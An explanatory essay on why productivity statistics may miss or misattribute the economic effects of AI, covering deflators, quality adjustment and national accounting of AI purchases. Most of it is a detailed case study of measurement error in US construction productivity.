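# Why productivity statistics may miss or misattribute the economic effects of AI

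## What a productivity figure measures and how it can mislead about AI

A productivity figure compares what an economy, industry or firm produces with the inputs it uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates output, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compares it with hours of work, equipment and other inputs. Economists watch the results because productivity growth lets incomes rise without people working longer. A technology that changes how people work should eventually affect the figures.

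Researchers disagree, even within the US central bank, about whether AI has shown up in productivity figures yet. The St. Louis Fed, in *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), interpreted unusually fast growth in that sector as an early sign of AI's effects. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found only a small effect on the economy as a whole and thought the recent pickup mostly predated generative AI. Both claims may be true, since the first concerns one sector and the second the whole economy. Judging either requires knowing what went into the productivity figure.

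### Output, prices and hours

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces for final use by consumers, government, foreign buyers, or businesses making a lasting investment. The flour a bakery buys is instead an intermediate input, a good or service that one business buys and uses up in making something else. An industry's value added is its sales minus what it bought from other industries, and value added across all industries sums to GDP.

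Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, work through an AI example for BEA. A telecommunications company pays a software firm $100 for an AI customer-service application. The software firm spends $20 on rent, electricity and repairs. Its value added is $80 and its suppliers' is $20, so GDP is $100, the amount the telecommunications company paid. Adding up all the sales would give $120 because it would count the suppliers' $20 twice.

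Those are dollar amounts, and dollar amounts also rise with prices. To get a quantity, statisticians divide by a deflator, a price index that turns money spent into an amount of output:

real output = nominal output ÷ deflator

Labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked. For modest changes, its growth is a subtraction:

labour productivity growth = real output growth − growth in hours

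The headline US productivity figure covers only the business sector. BLS's *Productivity Measures* explains that it excludes general government, private households and nonprofit institutions serving households because BEA estimates their output mainly from what they pay their workers. Measured output therefore follows measured input, and measured productivity hardly changes even if workers get more done. If a public benefits agency used AI to clear its backlog, the gain would not appear in the headline figure.

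Labour productivity can rise because people work with better methods, or simply because they have more equipment. Capital deepening is growth in labour productivity that comes from more capital per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to set it aside, by subtracting the growth of both labour and capital:

TFP growth = real output growth − (labour's share × labour growth) − (capital's share × capital growth)

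Each share is that input's fraction of total cost. Using cost shares as weights relies mainly on the assumptions of competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output). Under the same equation, labour productivity growth equals TFP growth plus capital deepening, which is capital's share times the growth in capital per hour. BLS adds a term for changes in the mix of workers, because an hour of an experienced engineer's work is a different input from an hour of a trainee's.

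TFP growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. It includes the effects of new technology, but also those of better management, economies of scale, the movement of resources between firms, and any errors in measuring output, capital or labour. BEA (2026), in the industry accounts it compiles with BLS, puts average US growth over 1997–2024 at 2.33 per cent a year, of which capital contributed 1.10 points, labour 0.58 and TFP 0.65. An error of 0.2 points a year in real output growth would therefore equal nearly a third of measured TFP growth.

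### One firm, two deflators

An imaginary translation agency has ten staff. In its first year it sells $1,200,000 of translations and buys $200,000 of goods and services from other businesses, so its value added is $1,000,000. In its second year sales are $1,270,800, purchases are $210,000 and value added is $1,060,800. Hours worked rise by 1 per cent, from 20,000 to 20,200, with the same mix of workers. Its computers and other capital grow by 3 per cent. Labour accounts for 70 per cent of cost and capital for 30 per cent.

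Suppose the official index shows translation prices rising 4 per cent. Real output in the second year is $1,060,800 ÷ 1.04 = $1,020,000, a rise of 2 per cent. Labour productivity grows by 2 − 1 = 1 per cent. TFP grows by 2 − (0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 3) = 0.4 per cent. Capital deepening accounts for the other 0.6 percentage points of labour productivity growth.

Now suppose, with everything else unchanged, that the translations also got better and half of the price rise reflected the improvement, so an index that adjusted for quality would have risen by 2 per cent.

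| | Prices up 4% | Prices up 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Real output in year two | $1,020,000 | $1,040,000 |
| Real output growth | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| TFP growth | 0.4% | 2.4% |

Two points off the deflator put two points on productivity, by either measure. The staff, the clients and the bank balance are the same in both columns, yet one column describes a sluggish business and the other a booming one. (Using a single index for value added is a simplification. Statisticians normally need one set of prices for what a firm sells and another for what it buys, which gives them two places to go wrong.)

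Quality adjustment changes a price index so that a better product counts as more output rather than as a higher price. One way to do this is the hedonic method, which uses regression, a statistical fit across many products on sale, to estimate how much each of a product's characteristics adds to its price. BLS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI* gives an example in which the regression finds that long sleeves add 0.15 to the logarithm of a shirt's price and pure cotton adds 0.25. A $20 short-sleeved shirt in a cotton blend is no longer sold, and a $30 long-sleeved shirt in pure cotton replaces it in the sample. With the new features, the old shirt would have cost 20 × e^0.40, or $29.84. BLS therefore counts 16 cents of the $10 difference as a price rise and the rest as quality.

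Adjusting prices for quality is easier for shirts than for software, because shops sell both sleeve lengths at once and statisticians can compare their prices in a regression. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, and suggest that added AI features may be part of the reason. If the price of a licence rises from $100 to $110 when the vendor adds an AI assistant, a statistician could count the extra $10 as inflation, extra output, or some of each. If the vendor adds the assistant to every licence it sells, statisticians no longer have a version without it on the market to use in the comparison.

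### Three routes into the accounts

How much a given AI product adds to GDP depends on who buys it and for what purpose.

The simplest case is a consumer paying for a chatbot. In the accounting study *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) classify a personal ChatGPT subscription as consumption, which adds directly to GDP. In productivity statistics, the subscription is part of the selling company's output, which is divided by that company's hours worked. If the customer cancels a television service to pay for the chatbot, total spending does not change. Neither GDP nor hours worked includes what she gains by using it at home, such as finishing a tax return in one evening instead of three.

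When a business buys the same subscription for its staff, the subscription is usually an intermediate input, so the purchase does not directly raise GDP. In another of the BEA examples, a software firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. GDP is $100, of which $25 is the AI company's value added and $75 is the software firm's. Corporate spending on AI could therefore grow enormously and only move value added from one industry to another. The effect on national productivity comes later and indirectly, if the software firm writes more programs or needs fewer hours for each. Highfill and colleagues expect such gains to end up in the software firm's operating surplus (roughly, its profit), where nobody can separate them from the rest.

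Labor productivity figures for detailed industries can also mislead, because BLS calculates them from sectoral output rather than value added. Sectoral output subtracts only what firms in an industry sell to one another. If an insurer replaces 1,000 hours of its clerks' time with an AI service from a technology company and handles the same claims as before, output per hour in insurance rises even if the service costs as much as the clerks did. Industry-level TFP accounts for purchased services, so comparing it with output per hour is a sensible check on any claim that AI has made an industry more productive.

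The remaining route is investment, in which a firm buys or builds something that will last. In the BEA's example, a telecommunications company develops its own AI application, spending $50 on research and $50 on writing software. This is own-account investment, meaning that the firm makes an asset for its own use. GDP rises by $100, as it did when the company bought its application from outside, and it rises before the application has answered any customers. In later years the software is part of the capital stock. If output per hour then rises only as much as would be expected from the extra capital, growth accounting records capital deepening and no change in TFP.

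Training a new AI model counts as investment too, provided the company books the cost as research and development. So do the servers in a data centre, but the United States imports many of them, and GDP excludes imports. When Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports, the contribution of technology investment to US growth in the first quarter of 2025 fell from more than one percentage point to about 0.3. The imported servers still add to the US capital stock and count towards capital deepening.

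Whether software counts as an intermediate input or an investment depends partly on the length of the contract. The UN's *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the international rulebook for national accounts, classifies a software licence as an asset if it lasts more than a year, or if it lasts one year and renews automatically. A shorter licence is an intermediate input. If two firms used the same AI tool for the same work, one on a monthly plan and the other on a three-year licence, only the second firm's payments would count directly towards GDP.

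The US accounts have no line for AI that a reader could use to add up the three routes. Strassner, in *AI Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, describes a recommendation that countries show AI separately within computer software if they find this useful. Arora (2026), BEA's director, promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of 2026. Such figures would measure the production of AI, not its effect on the productivity of its users.

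### Missed and misattributed effects

Productivity figures can miss AI's effects or misattribute them, and the two problems have different remedies. A missed effect is a real economic change that does not enter measured output or inputs. A misattributed effect is one that statisticians measure but credit to the wrong cause, industry, input or country.

Free chatbots can benefit people in ways that GDP does not record. Someone who uses one to draft a letter to a landlord instead of paying for advice is better off, but there is no sale to record, and GDP may even fall by the adviser's fee. The UN draft would show the consumption of free platform services only in an extended account, which supplements the main tables. Rearranging the existing figures cannot recover this kind of value because they never included it.

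The effects of AI that comes inside ordinary business software can be misattributed. BEA points out that the accounts may not record such AI directly as an input. When a property company gets more done with it, GDP correctly includes the extra output, but the gain may appear as TFP growth in real estate, as though property managers had found a better way of working by themselves. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, point out more generally that any output or input that statisticians mismeasure, or fail to measure, ends up in the TFP residual.

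A bad deflator can cause statistics to both miss growth and misattribute it. If the price index for software rises too fast, measured real software investment is too low, and some growth is missing from GDP. The measured stock of software is then also too small, so part of what software contributes to the firms using it is counted as TFP instead of capital deepening.

Something similar happened with computers. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 about the missing productivity gains from information technology, and according to Highfill and Samuels, it took about 13 years for economists to agree that the technology had contributed a great deal. This was partly because computers took time to spread and data took time to accumulate, and partly because the statistics had to change. BLS extended hedonic prices for information technology in the late 1990s, and BEA began to count software as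 investment only in 1999. The episode shows that a weak productivity figure doesn't prove a technology is doing nothing. It doesn't justify assuming that AI is already producing hidden gains, however, because the production and use of computers really did accelerate in those years.

US construction is a useful test case for telling these possibilities apart because economists have checked its measured productivity decline by several independent methods. BEA notes that they still disagree about whether mismeasurement, regulation or a true loss of efficiency is responsible, so the case also suggests how much such checks can resolve.

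## How the price index produces construction's measured decline

Official data show US construction productivity falling for half a century. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, calculated from BEA accounts that real value added per worker was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970. Construction productivity grew faster than the whole economy's through the 1950s and well into the 1960s, but then it declined, and by 2020 both labour productivity and TFP were below their 1950 levels. Over the same seventy years, labour productivity nearly quadrupled in the whole economy and rose more than ninefold in manufacturing, which also puts physical objects together.

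BLS figures for a shorter period are similar. Federal Reserve Board economists Garcia and Molloy (2023), in *Can Measurement Error Explain Slow Productivity Growth in Construction?*, report that output per hour in construction fell by 0.5 per cent a year from 1987 to 2019. Construction was the only major industry where productivity fell. In the next slowest, transportation and services, it grew by 1.2 per cent a year. Potter (2025) lists several more studies that find flat or falling construction productivity. Where these studies use the same official price indexes, they share any errors in those indexes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

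Goolsbee and Syverson also estimated what the decline cost the country. Construction labour productivity fell by about 1 per cent a year from 1970 to 2020. Had it grown by 1 per cent instead, the difference would have been 2 points a year. They multiplied this by construction's Domar weight, which is an industry's total sales divided by GDP and averaged 0.090:

2 points × 0.090 = 0.18 points a year

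Over fifty years, that would have made national labour productivity about 10 per cent higher.

The Domar weight is about twice construction's average 4.3 per cent share of GDP because total sales include the timber, concrete and other inputs that builders buy. It therefore suits a productivity gain that saves on purchased inputs as well as on labour and capital. But the 1 per cent decline is in value added per worker, which excludes purchased inputs, so the natural weight is the 4.3 per cent share. That gives 0.086 points a year, about half of the 0.18 from the Domar weight. Goolsbee and Syverson say that series using total sales show similar patterns, so 0.18 is defensible, but it looks more like the top of a range for the direct effect than a central estimate.

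*Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) cites a much larger estimate by Foerster and co-authors, of 0.75 percentage points of lost GDP growth a year. Multiplying by a fixed weight ignores any extra investment that cheaper buildings would encourage in other industries, which may explain part of the difference. All these estimates take the measured decline as given, so if part of the decline is a measurement error, part of the estimated loss is too.

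(Goolsbee and Syverson's figures here come from the February 2022 version of their paper. A later summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute repeats the 0.18 and the 10 per cent. The paper has since become a chapter in Basu, Eldridge and colleagues' *Technology, Productivity, and Economic Growth* (2025), and anyone quoting the numbers should say which version they used.)

### Where the decline enters the arithmetic

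A false decline in productivity could come from the count of workers, the dollars or the price index.

Overcounting of workers doesn't seem to explain the measured decline in construction productivity. Goolsbee and Syverson compared three official series for construction employment and found that they moved almost identically before and after 1970. All three grew more slowly after 1970, whereas an overcount large enough to create a false decline should have made them grow faster. A shortage of equipment doesn't explain the decline either, since capital per worker rose slightly faster in construction than in the economy as a whole.

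Construction's share of GDP had no long-run trend between 1950 and 2020, so its value added in current dollars grew about as fast as the rest of the economy's. If an industry keeps its share of current-dollar GDP while its measured real output falls behind, the difference has to come from the deflators.

| Average price growth per year | 1950–69 | 1970–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction value added | 2.40% | 5.47% |
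| GDP | 2.42% | 3.37% |

The two indexes were practically the same for twenty years. Construction prices then rose 2.1 percentage points a year faster, which compounds over fifty years to a relative price about 2.7 times as high.

Goolsbee and Syverson then recalculated construction productivity with the GDP deflator in place of the construction deflator. Instead of declining over the fifty years, productivity grew throughout and nearly kept pace with the rest of the economy. As with the translation agency, taking 2.1 points a year off price growth adds 2.1 points to productivity growth, so a fall of about 1 per cent a year becomes a rise of about 1 per cent.

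Goolsbee and Syverson warn against concluding that the construction index is wrong. To see why, suppose a barber gives ten haircuts a day in both 1970 and 2020, while the price of a haircut rises two percentage points a year faster than prices in general. Dividing his takings by the GDP deflator measures how much they would buy, so it would show his productivity growing by 2 per cent a year even though the number of haircuts has not changed.

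A relative price increase is also just what a real productivity decline would produce:

output price growth ≈ input price growth − TFP growth + growth in profit margins

If builders need more hours and more material for each building, its price must rise faster than the prices of what goes into it. Construction prices could also have risen because inputs became more expensive or margins widened. Goolsbee and Syverson found that the prices of builders' materials and other purchases tracked the GDP deflator. Construction pay per worker rose only 0.14 points a year faster than pay elsewhere, and the ratio of revenue to cost, a rough measure of margins, rose by 0.024 per cent a year. These changes are far too small to explain the 2.1-point gap. Either builders needed more inputs for each unit of output, or the price index developed a large new error.

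Following Syverson's earlier work, the two economists point out that a constant error can't explain a change in measured growth. If a price index had always overstated inflation by two percentage points, measured productivity growth would have been two points too low in the 1950s as well, and the error couldn't explain the later downturn. To explain it, the error must have grown in the late 1960s. The same condition applies to AI, so long-standing problems in measuring software prices cannot by themselves explain a recent speed-up or slowdown in productivity growth.

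### How statisticians deflate a building

Buildings are hard to price because almost no two are alike. To estimate real output, statisticians divide spending on each of 22 kinds of construction by a deflator for that kind, then add up the results. BEA and BLS don't have a good price index for every kind, so they deflate some kinds with an index made for another.

The most important price index is the Census Bureau's index for new single-family houses. According to Garcia and Molloy, the bureau runs a hedonic regression on newly built homes in each period to estimate how much the value of the structure depends on its floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms, garage, type of outside wall, heating and a few other features. It uses these estimates to price a fixed bundle of features at different dates. The Laspeyres version uses the average house of 2005 as the bundle, and the Paasche version uses the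 average house of the current period. The bureau then takes the geometric mean of the two.

In a simplified example with two features, the average house in 2005 has 2,000 square feet at $100 each and two bathrooms at $20,000 each, so it is worth $240,000. Some years later, the average house has 2,500 square feet at $120 each and three bathrooms at $22,000 each, so it is worth $366,000.

- Price of the 2005 house at the new rates: $284,000 ÷ $240,000 = 1.183
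- Price of the new house, against the old rates: $366,000 ÷ $310,000 = 1.181
- Geometric mean: 1.182

The average house costs 52.5 per cent more, but the price index rises only 18.2 per cent, so the rest counts as a 29 per cent increase in real output per house. The method works well for characteristics included in the regression, but kitchen countertops aren't among them. If builders switch from laminate to granite and charge more, the price index counts the extra charge as inflation, and measured real output is too low. Garcia and Molloy tested the effect of such unmeasured improvements and found it too small to overturn the picture of weak growth.

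Land may also distort the price index. The price of a house built for sale includes its plot, so the Census Bureau multiplies that price by a fixed factor of 0.84 to remove the land and some other costs. If land's share of the price had risen, the index would rise too fast. Estimated spending on new houses would too, because it uses the same factor, so the two errors would cancel for new houses but not where the index deflates other kinds of building. Garcia and Molloy doubt that the error is large, partly because lots for new houses were about 30 per cent smaller in 2019 than in 1986.

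The single-family index does deflate a good deal besides new houses:

| Price index | Share of construction spending deflated, 1987–2019 |
|---|---|
| Single-family houses: new houses | 31.4% |
| Single-family houses: home improvements | 6.6% |
| Single-family houses: non-residential building | 8.3% |
| Multifamily housing (two indexes) | 4.9% |
| Producer price indexes for five kinds of building | 10.4% |
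| Turner building cost index | 8.3% |
| BEA non-residential indexes | 7.5% |
| Indexes of input costs | 22.6% |

Until 1997, BEA deflated all non-residential building with an average of the house index and a cost index from the Turner Construction Company. It still does this for hotels, so for a given amount of spending on hotels, a rise in house prices lowers measured real hotel construction.

From 2005 onwards, BLS introduced producer price indexes for warehouses, schools, offices and industrial buildings, and later for health care buildings. BLS defines a standard building in great detail, specifying 12 materials for a warehouse floor alone. It then asks builders what the building's components would cost and adds information on their profit margins. Because the building stays the same from one survey to the next, better materials are unlikely to be counted as price increases.

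*Productivity Growth in Construction*, a 2016 paper by BLS economists Sveikauskas, Rowe and colleagues, compares these new indexes with the old average of house prices and the Turner index. From late 2006 to the end of 2012, the growth rate of industrial building prices was 2.3 per cent on the new index and 0.1 per cent on the old average. Over the next two years, the new index grew by 3.0 per cent and the old average by 5.9 per cent. The old average was a poor stand-in because it followed house prices through the crash and the recovery. It would have overstated real industrial construction in the first period and understated it in the second.

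A poorly matched price index can badly distort measured productivity for a few years without explaining a fifty-year trend. As an extreme test, Garcia and Molloy replaced the house index in non-residential building with average prices for the whole nonfarm business sector, which rose 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly. This changes construction productivity growth by about 0.12 points a year, because it affects only 8.3 per cent of construction spending.

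They also worked out how wrong the house index would have to be to explain the whole shortfall in construction productivity growth. That growth was a bit more than 2 points a year below the business average, and the index deflates 46 per cent of spending, so the index would have to overstate inflation by about 4.5 points a year. It rose by about 3.25 per cent a year, so the true dollar price of a given house would have fallen by 1.25 per cent a year for three decades while wages and other building costs rose, which seems very unlikely.

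### Deflating by the cost of inputs

The input-cost indexes, which deflate nearly a quarter of construction spending, are flawed because they contain no building prices and follow only the cost of labour, materials or both. Two of them make up two-thirds of the deflator for home improvements, and the single-family house index makes up the other third. Statisticians also use input-cost indexes for some utility and telephone structures.

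Suppose a builder spends $100,000 on inputs in each of two years and charges customers the same total. Input prices don't change, but better methods let the crew finish 11 garages in the second year instead of 10. The price of a garage falls from $10,000 to $9,091.

- Deflating by input prices: $100,000 ÷ 1.0000 = $100,000, so real output grows by 0 per cent.
- Deflating by garage prices: $100,000 ÷ 0.9091 = $110,000, so real output grows by 10 per cent.

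The extra garage has vanished from the first line, and it would vanish whatever numbers the example used. When revenue equals cost, it is the price of inputs times the quantity of inputs. Dividing by an index of input prices leaves the quantity of inputs. Productivity is then inputs divided by inputs, which cannot grow. (Strictly, it is TFP that can't grow. Output per hour could still rise if each worker used more materials or equipment.)

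Before the 1970s, statisticians deflated almost all construction this way. They moved towards output prices during the 1970s and 1980s, around the time measured productivity began to fall. The switch could in principle have produced the whole turning point, but Garcia and Molloy cite a 1991 study by Paul Pieper, which found that three historical BEA methods gave similar price growth for 1963–82 despite the switch.

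The remaining input-cost indexes seem to distort measured productivity only a little. If builders were becoming more productive, input costs should have risen faster than the price of finished work. But from 1987 to 2019, construction labour costs rose by 2.9 per cent a year and the prices of inputs to home maintenance by 2.6 per cent, while the single-family index rose by 3.2 per cent. Even after lowering that index by their highest estimate of its quality error, Garcia and Molloy put the resulting bias in construction productivity growth at 0.05 percentage points a year for home improvements. Utility and telephone structures add perhaps 0.03 points, though Garcia and Molloy had no output prices for these and assumed a similar error.

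### Matching the price index to the building

Sveikauskas and his BLS colleagues measured productivity only in construction industries that had a suitable price index of their own, rather than estimating the error in the whole sector's deflator. They found four such industries: single-family housing, multifamily housing, highways and bridges, and industrial buildings.

In Sveikauskas, Rowe and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring productivity growth in construction*, the growth rates were as follows:

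| Labour productivity growth per year | Period | Builders' own hours | Including subcontractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-family, adjusted for housing cycle | 1987–2016 | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Single-family, first year to last | 1987–2016 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Multifamily, adjusted for housing cycle | 1987–2016 | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Multifamily, first year to last | 1987–2016 | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| Highways, streets and bridges | 2002–16 | 0.0% | −2.2% |
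| Industrial buildings | 2006–16 | 5.3% | 5.5% |

The adjusted rates come from a regression of productivity on time and the number of housing starts. A 1 per cent increase in starts was associated with a 0.4 per cent increase in single-family productivity, so a comparison of two years depends heavily on where each falls in the housing cycle. Adjusting for the cycle raises the single-family growth rate from 0.4 to 1.1 per cent.

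The last column matters even more because a builder's revenue includes subcontractors' work, but the standard count of hours does not. Hiring a concrete firm to pour the foundations therefore raises a builder's measured productivity, much as the insurer's rose when it replaced its clerks with an AI service. In 2012, subcontractors supplied about 44 per cent of the hours in single-family housing, 75 per cent in multifamily housing and 85 per cent in industrial building.

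Nobody records which building a subcontracted carpenter is working on, so the BLS team had to estimate it. They assumed that a dollar of alteration work takes twice as much labour as a dollar of new construction, and a dollar of repair work three times as much. If carpenters earn 60 per cent of their revenue from new construction and 20 per cent each from alterations and repairs, new construction takes 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.6), or 37.5 per cent, of their hours. Changing the ratios did not greatly alter the results. The figures that include subcontractors are rougher, but they compare output with the labour that produced it, and they seem to me the better guide to efficiency on site.

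Even a matched price index can be revised, which changes the productivity estimates based on it. In 2016 Sveikauskas and colleagues reported that highway productivity grew 3.2 per cent a year over 2002–14, and concluded that productivity was rising in all four industries. The Federal Highway Administration revised its highway cost index in 2017. The new version rose faster, and estimated highway productivity growth for 2002–16 was zero. The industrial estimate rose because the team found an error in its calculations. It had published growth of 2.3 per cent a year for 2006–14, but the correct figure was about 4.8 per cent.

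The results weaken the claim that productivity has fallen in every kind of construction, but they don't show what happened to the sector as a whole, because the four industries accounted for only about 11 per cent of its hours in 2012. Contractors, remodellers and repair firms worked most of the remaining hours, and good price indexes for them are scarce. Sveikauskas and colleagues tentatively estimated that between 2007 and 2012 productivity fell by 5.0 per cent a year among roofing contractors, 3.1 per cent in concrete and 1.6 per cent in plumbing, and rose by 1.4 per cent a year in electrical work. They did not consider these estimates reliable, because the period included the housing crash and the available price indexes covered only non-residential jobs.

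Sector productivity can also fall when work shifts to less productive industries within construction. In 1987, for-sale housebuilders produced $129 of output per hour and residential remodellers $45, so moving hours from housebuilding to remodelling lowers the average even if both stay as productive as before. To measure this effect, the BLS team kept each industry's productivity at its 1987 level and changed only its share of hours. By 2012 the shift had lowered sector productivity by almost 10 per cent, or 0.4 percentage points a year. About half of that decline came after 2007, when housebuilding collapsed, so some of it may have been temporary.

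According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Labor Productivity* (2025), productivity in industrial building rose by 45.7 per cent in 2023, as output grew by 49.5 per cent and hours by 2.6 per cent, and by another 16 per cent in 2024. These figures leave out subcontractors, who had supplied 85 per cent of the industry's hours in 2012. Builders may have become somewhat more efficient, but such a large jump is much easier to explain if most of the people doing the extra work were employed by subcontractors.

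## Testing the construction figures with quality data and physical counts

Even a price index for the right kind of building can miss improvements in quality. The Census Bureau's index for new houses leaves out better windows, flooring, insulation and countertops. In *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, Garcia and Molloy (2025) looked for such unmeasured quality in three ways, covering 1987 to 2019. The paper is a revision of the 2023 study, with a few different numbers.

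A feature missing from the data doesn't always bias the index. Bigger houses tend to have better kitchens, so the regression's estimated price for floor area already includes part of the value of a better kitchen. The bias comes only from improvements beyond what a house's size and other recorded features would predict.

### Quality ratings and energy bills

Tax assessors in many American counties grade the materials and workmanship of houses. Garcia and Molloy compared these grades with the sale prices of new homes from 2000 to 2019. Among houses with similar recorded features, those with a high grade sold for about 18 per cent more, so buyers pay for quality that the Census index leaves out. But the share of graded new homes that received a high grade rose only from 46 per cent in 2000–04 to 52 per cent in 2014–19, which would have added about 1 per cent to average prices.

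Residents' ratings changed even less. In the US government's American Housing Survey, 48 per cent of people in new homes from the 1970s and 1980s gave their home ten out of ten, compared with 49 per cent of people in new homes from 2000–19.

Neither result proves that quality stood still. An assessor in 2019 probably compares a house with others of its day, and so does the family living in it. Garcia and Molloy therefore made a deliberately extreme assumption, that no new house was of high quality in 1987 and every new house was in 2019. The whole 18 per cent premium then counts as unmeasured improvement:

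ln(1.18) ÷ 32 years = 0.5 per cent a year

This ceiling is sensible only if houses improved over 32 years by no more than the gap between a good house and an ordinary one today. That seems plausible, but the same assumption would fail for mobile phones, since the cheapest model on sale now is far better than the best of 1987.

Energy efficiency is easier to measure because it affects utility bills. Garcia and Molloy adjusted households' spending on energy and water for changes in utility prices, then compared houses of similar size in the same region. The newer houses used $742 less a year, a saving of about a fifth. To turn the annual saving into a value, they divided it by a cap rate, which is a property's yearly rental income as a share of its price:

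$742 ÷ 0.053 = $14,000

That is about 7 per cent of the value of an average structure, or 0.23 per cent a year over thirty years. In 2023 Garcia and Molloy used a cap rate of 9.4 per cent, from a large landlord's annual report, and got 0.13 per cent. The choice of cap rate nearly doubles the estimate, but the estimate is small either way. Adding it to the 0.5 per cent might count some improvements twice, because assessors may already give better grades to well-insulated houses.

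### Pricing the same house twice

R.S. Means publishes guides that American builders use to estimate the cost of a job. The guides add up materials, installation and overheads for each part of a building. Garcia and Molloy used them to price eight houses, with one or two storeys and four levels of quality, in 1987 and 2019. They specified details such as roof type and kitchen countertop length. A one-storey house of average quality, with 1,200 square feet and laminate countertops, cost $77,908 to build in 1987 and $220,808 in 2019, a rise of 3.3 per cent a year. The average rise for all eight houses was 3.2 per cent a year, the same as the Census index.

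If a general move from laminate to granite countertops had pushed up the Census index, the cost of a house still built with laminate should have risen more slowly than the index. It didn't, which suggests that the index's bias is close to zero.

The specification did change somewhat, though. By 2019 the guides' average-quality house had a reinforced and insulated foundation, which it had lacked in 1987, so some of the extra cost may reflect better quality. The same kind of comparison gives a different result for apartments. Garcia and Molloy cite a study by Eriksen and Orlando, who used R.S. Means to price two types of apartment building from 2012 to 2020. The costs rose by less than 2 per cent a year, while the Census index for multifamily housing rose by 5 per cent. Rising design and management costs could account for part of the gap. That index also deflates only 2.3 per cent of construction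 spending, so even a large error in it would hardly affect the sector's figures.

### Estimating the effect of what nobody recorded

The economist Emily Oster devised a method for judging how far missing variables might distort a regression. Garcia and Molloy applied it to the rise in house prices between the two generations of homes in the American Housing Survey. Allowing for size, bathrooms and other recorded features removes part of the rise. If these features explain a lot of the variation in prices but remove only a little of the rise, the features still missing probably wouldn't remove much more. The formula is

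β* ≈ β − δ × (β₀ − β) × (Rmax − R) ÷ (R − R₀)

where:

- β₀ is the price rise, in logarithms, before allowing for recorded features, and β is the rise after allowing for them.
- R₀ and R are the shares of the variation in prices that the two regressions explain.
- Rmax is the share that a regression with every relevant feature would explain. Oster suggests 1.3 × R.
- δ is the importance of the missing features relative to the recorded ones. Oster suggests 1.
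- β* is the estimated price rise with quality fully held constant.

With the survey's figures, this gives

0.989 − 1 × (1.191 − 0.989) × (0.858 − 0.66) ÷ (0.66 − 0.48) = 0.767

Over thirty years, 0.989 amounts to price growth of 3.35 per cent a year, and 0.767 amounts to 2.59 per cent. Unmeasured quality could therefore have added up to 0.8 percentage points a year to the index. Garcia and Molloy used sale prices for 2000–19 instead and estimated 0.2 points a year.

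Setting δ at 1 means assuming that windows, finishes and other unrecorded features together mattered as much as size and bathrooms. This looks generous, because the recorded features improved a great deal. The share of new houses with at least three bathrooms rose from 11 to 35 per cent, and the share larger than 2,500 square feet rose from 27 to 44 per cent. But the 0.8-point limit depends on this assumption, which nobody can test directly. Doubling δ would roughly double the bias, to about 1.5 points.

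### Adding up the errors

To find the effect on the whole sector, Garcia and Molloy applied the 0.8 points to the single-family and multifamily indexes, which together deflate 48.8 per cent of construction spending. They assumed half as much bias in several other indexes, covering 28.3 per cent, and none in the producer price indexes with very detailed specifications. Combining their two versions gives these upper estimates:

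| Source of error | Effect on productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| Unmeasured quality, single-family and multifamily indexes | 0.39 |
| Unmeasured quality, other indexes | 0.11 |
| Using input costs instead of output prices | 0.08 |
| Using house prices for non-residential building | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.70 |

In 2023 Garcia and Molloy put the total error at three-quarters of a percentage point "at the very most". Correcting for it would raise average growth over 1987–2019 from about −0.5 per cent a year to +0.2. The 2025 version of their paper leaves out the last error in the table, so the total is 0.58 points and the correction raises growth from −0.45 per cent to +0.13. If the R.S. Means comparison is right and there was almost no unmeasured improvement in quality, growth stays at about −0.4 per cent.

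Even with δ at 2, construction productivity would have grown by only about 0.6 per cent a year, half the rate of the next slowest major industry. The data don't show whether it rose or fell slightly, but they make it very hard to argue that it kept up with the rest of the economy.

Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng published a similar correction in 2026. After correcting for unmeasured housing quality and the use of house prices to deflate other buildings, Peng estimated growth of −0.3 per cent a year over 1990–2024 instead of −1.0. The correction is again 0.7 points, but from a lower starting figure, so a small decline remains. The agreement on its size is only limited confirmation, because Peng corrected for two of the same errors. Peng's period also includes 2020–22, which Garcia and Molloy left out. Fewer builders answered the government's spending survey in 2020, and rising input costs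 probably distorted measured output in the following two years.

### Counting houses and floor area

Physical counts don't depend on price indexes. Goolsbee and Syverson divided the number of new homes completed each year by the number of employees in housebuilding, for 1990 to 2020. Single-family builders completed an average of 2.63 houses per employee in the first five years of the series and 2.35 in the last five. For apartments, the average fell from 10.6 to 10.0.

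A fitted trend line for single-family houses falls by roughly 1 per cent a year, close to the official decline for the whole sector. But the drop from 2.63 to 2.35 averages only about 0.4 per cent a year. The housing crash in the second half of the period probably made the trend line steeper.

The average new single-family house also grew, from 1,660 square feet in 1973 to 2,480 in 2020. Floor area per employee in single-family building rose by 37.4 square feet a year after 1990, or about 0.5 per cent of its average of 7,120, while labour productivity in the whole economy grew by 2.0 per cent a year. Whether single-family housebuilders became more or less productive therefore depends on whether output is measured in houses or square feet.

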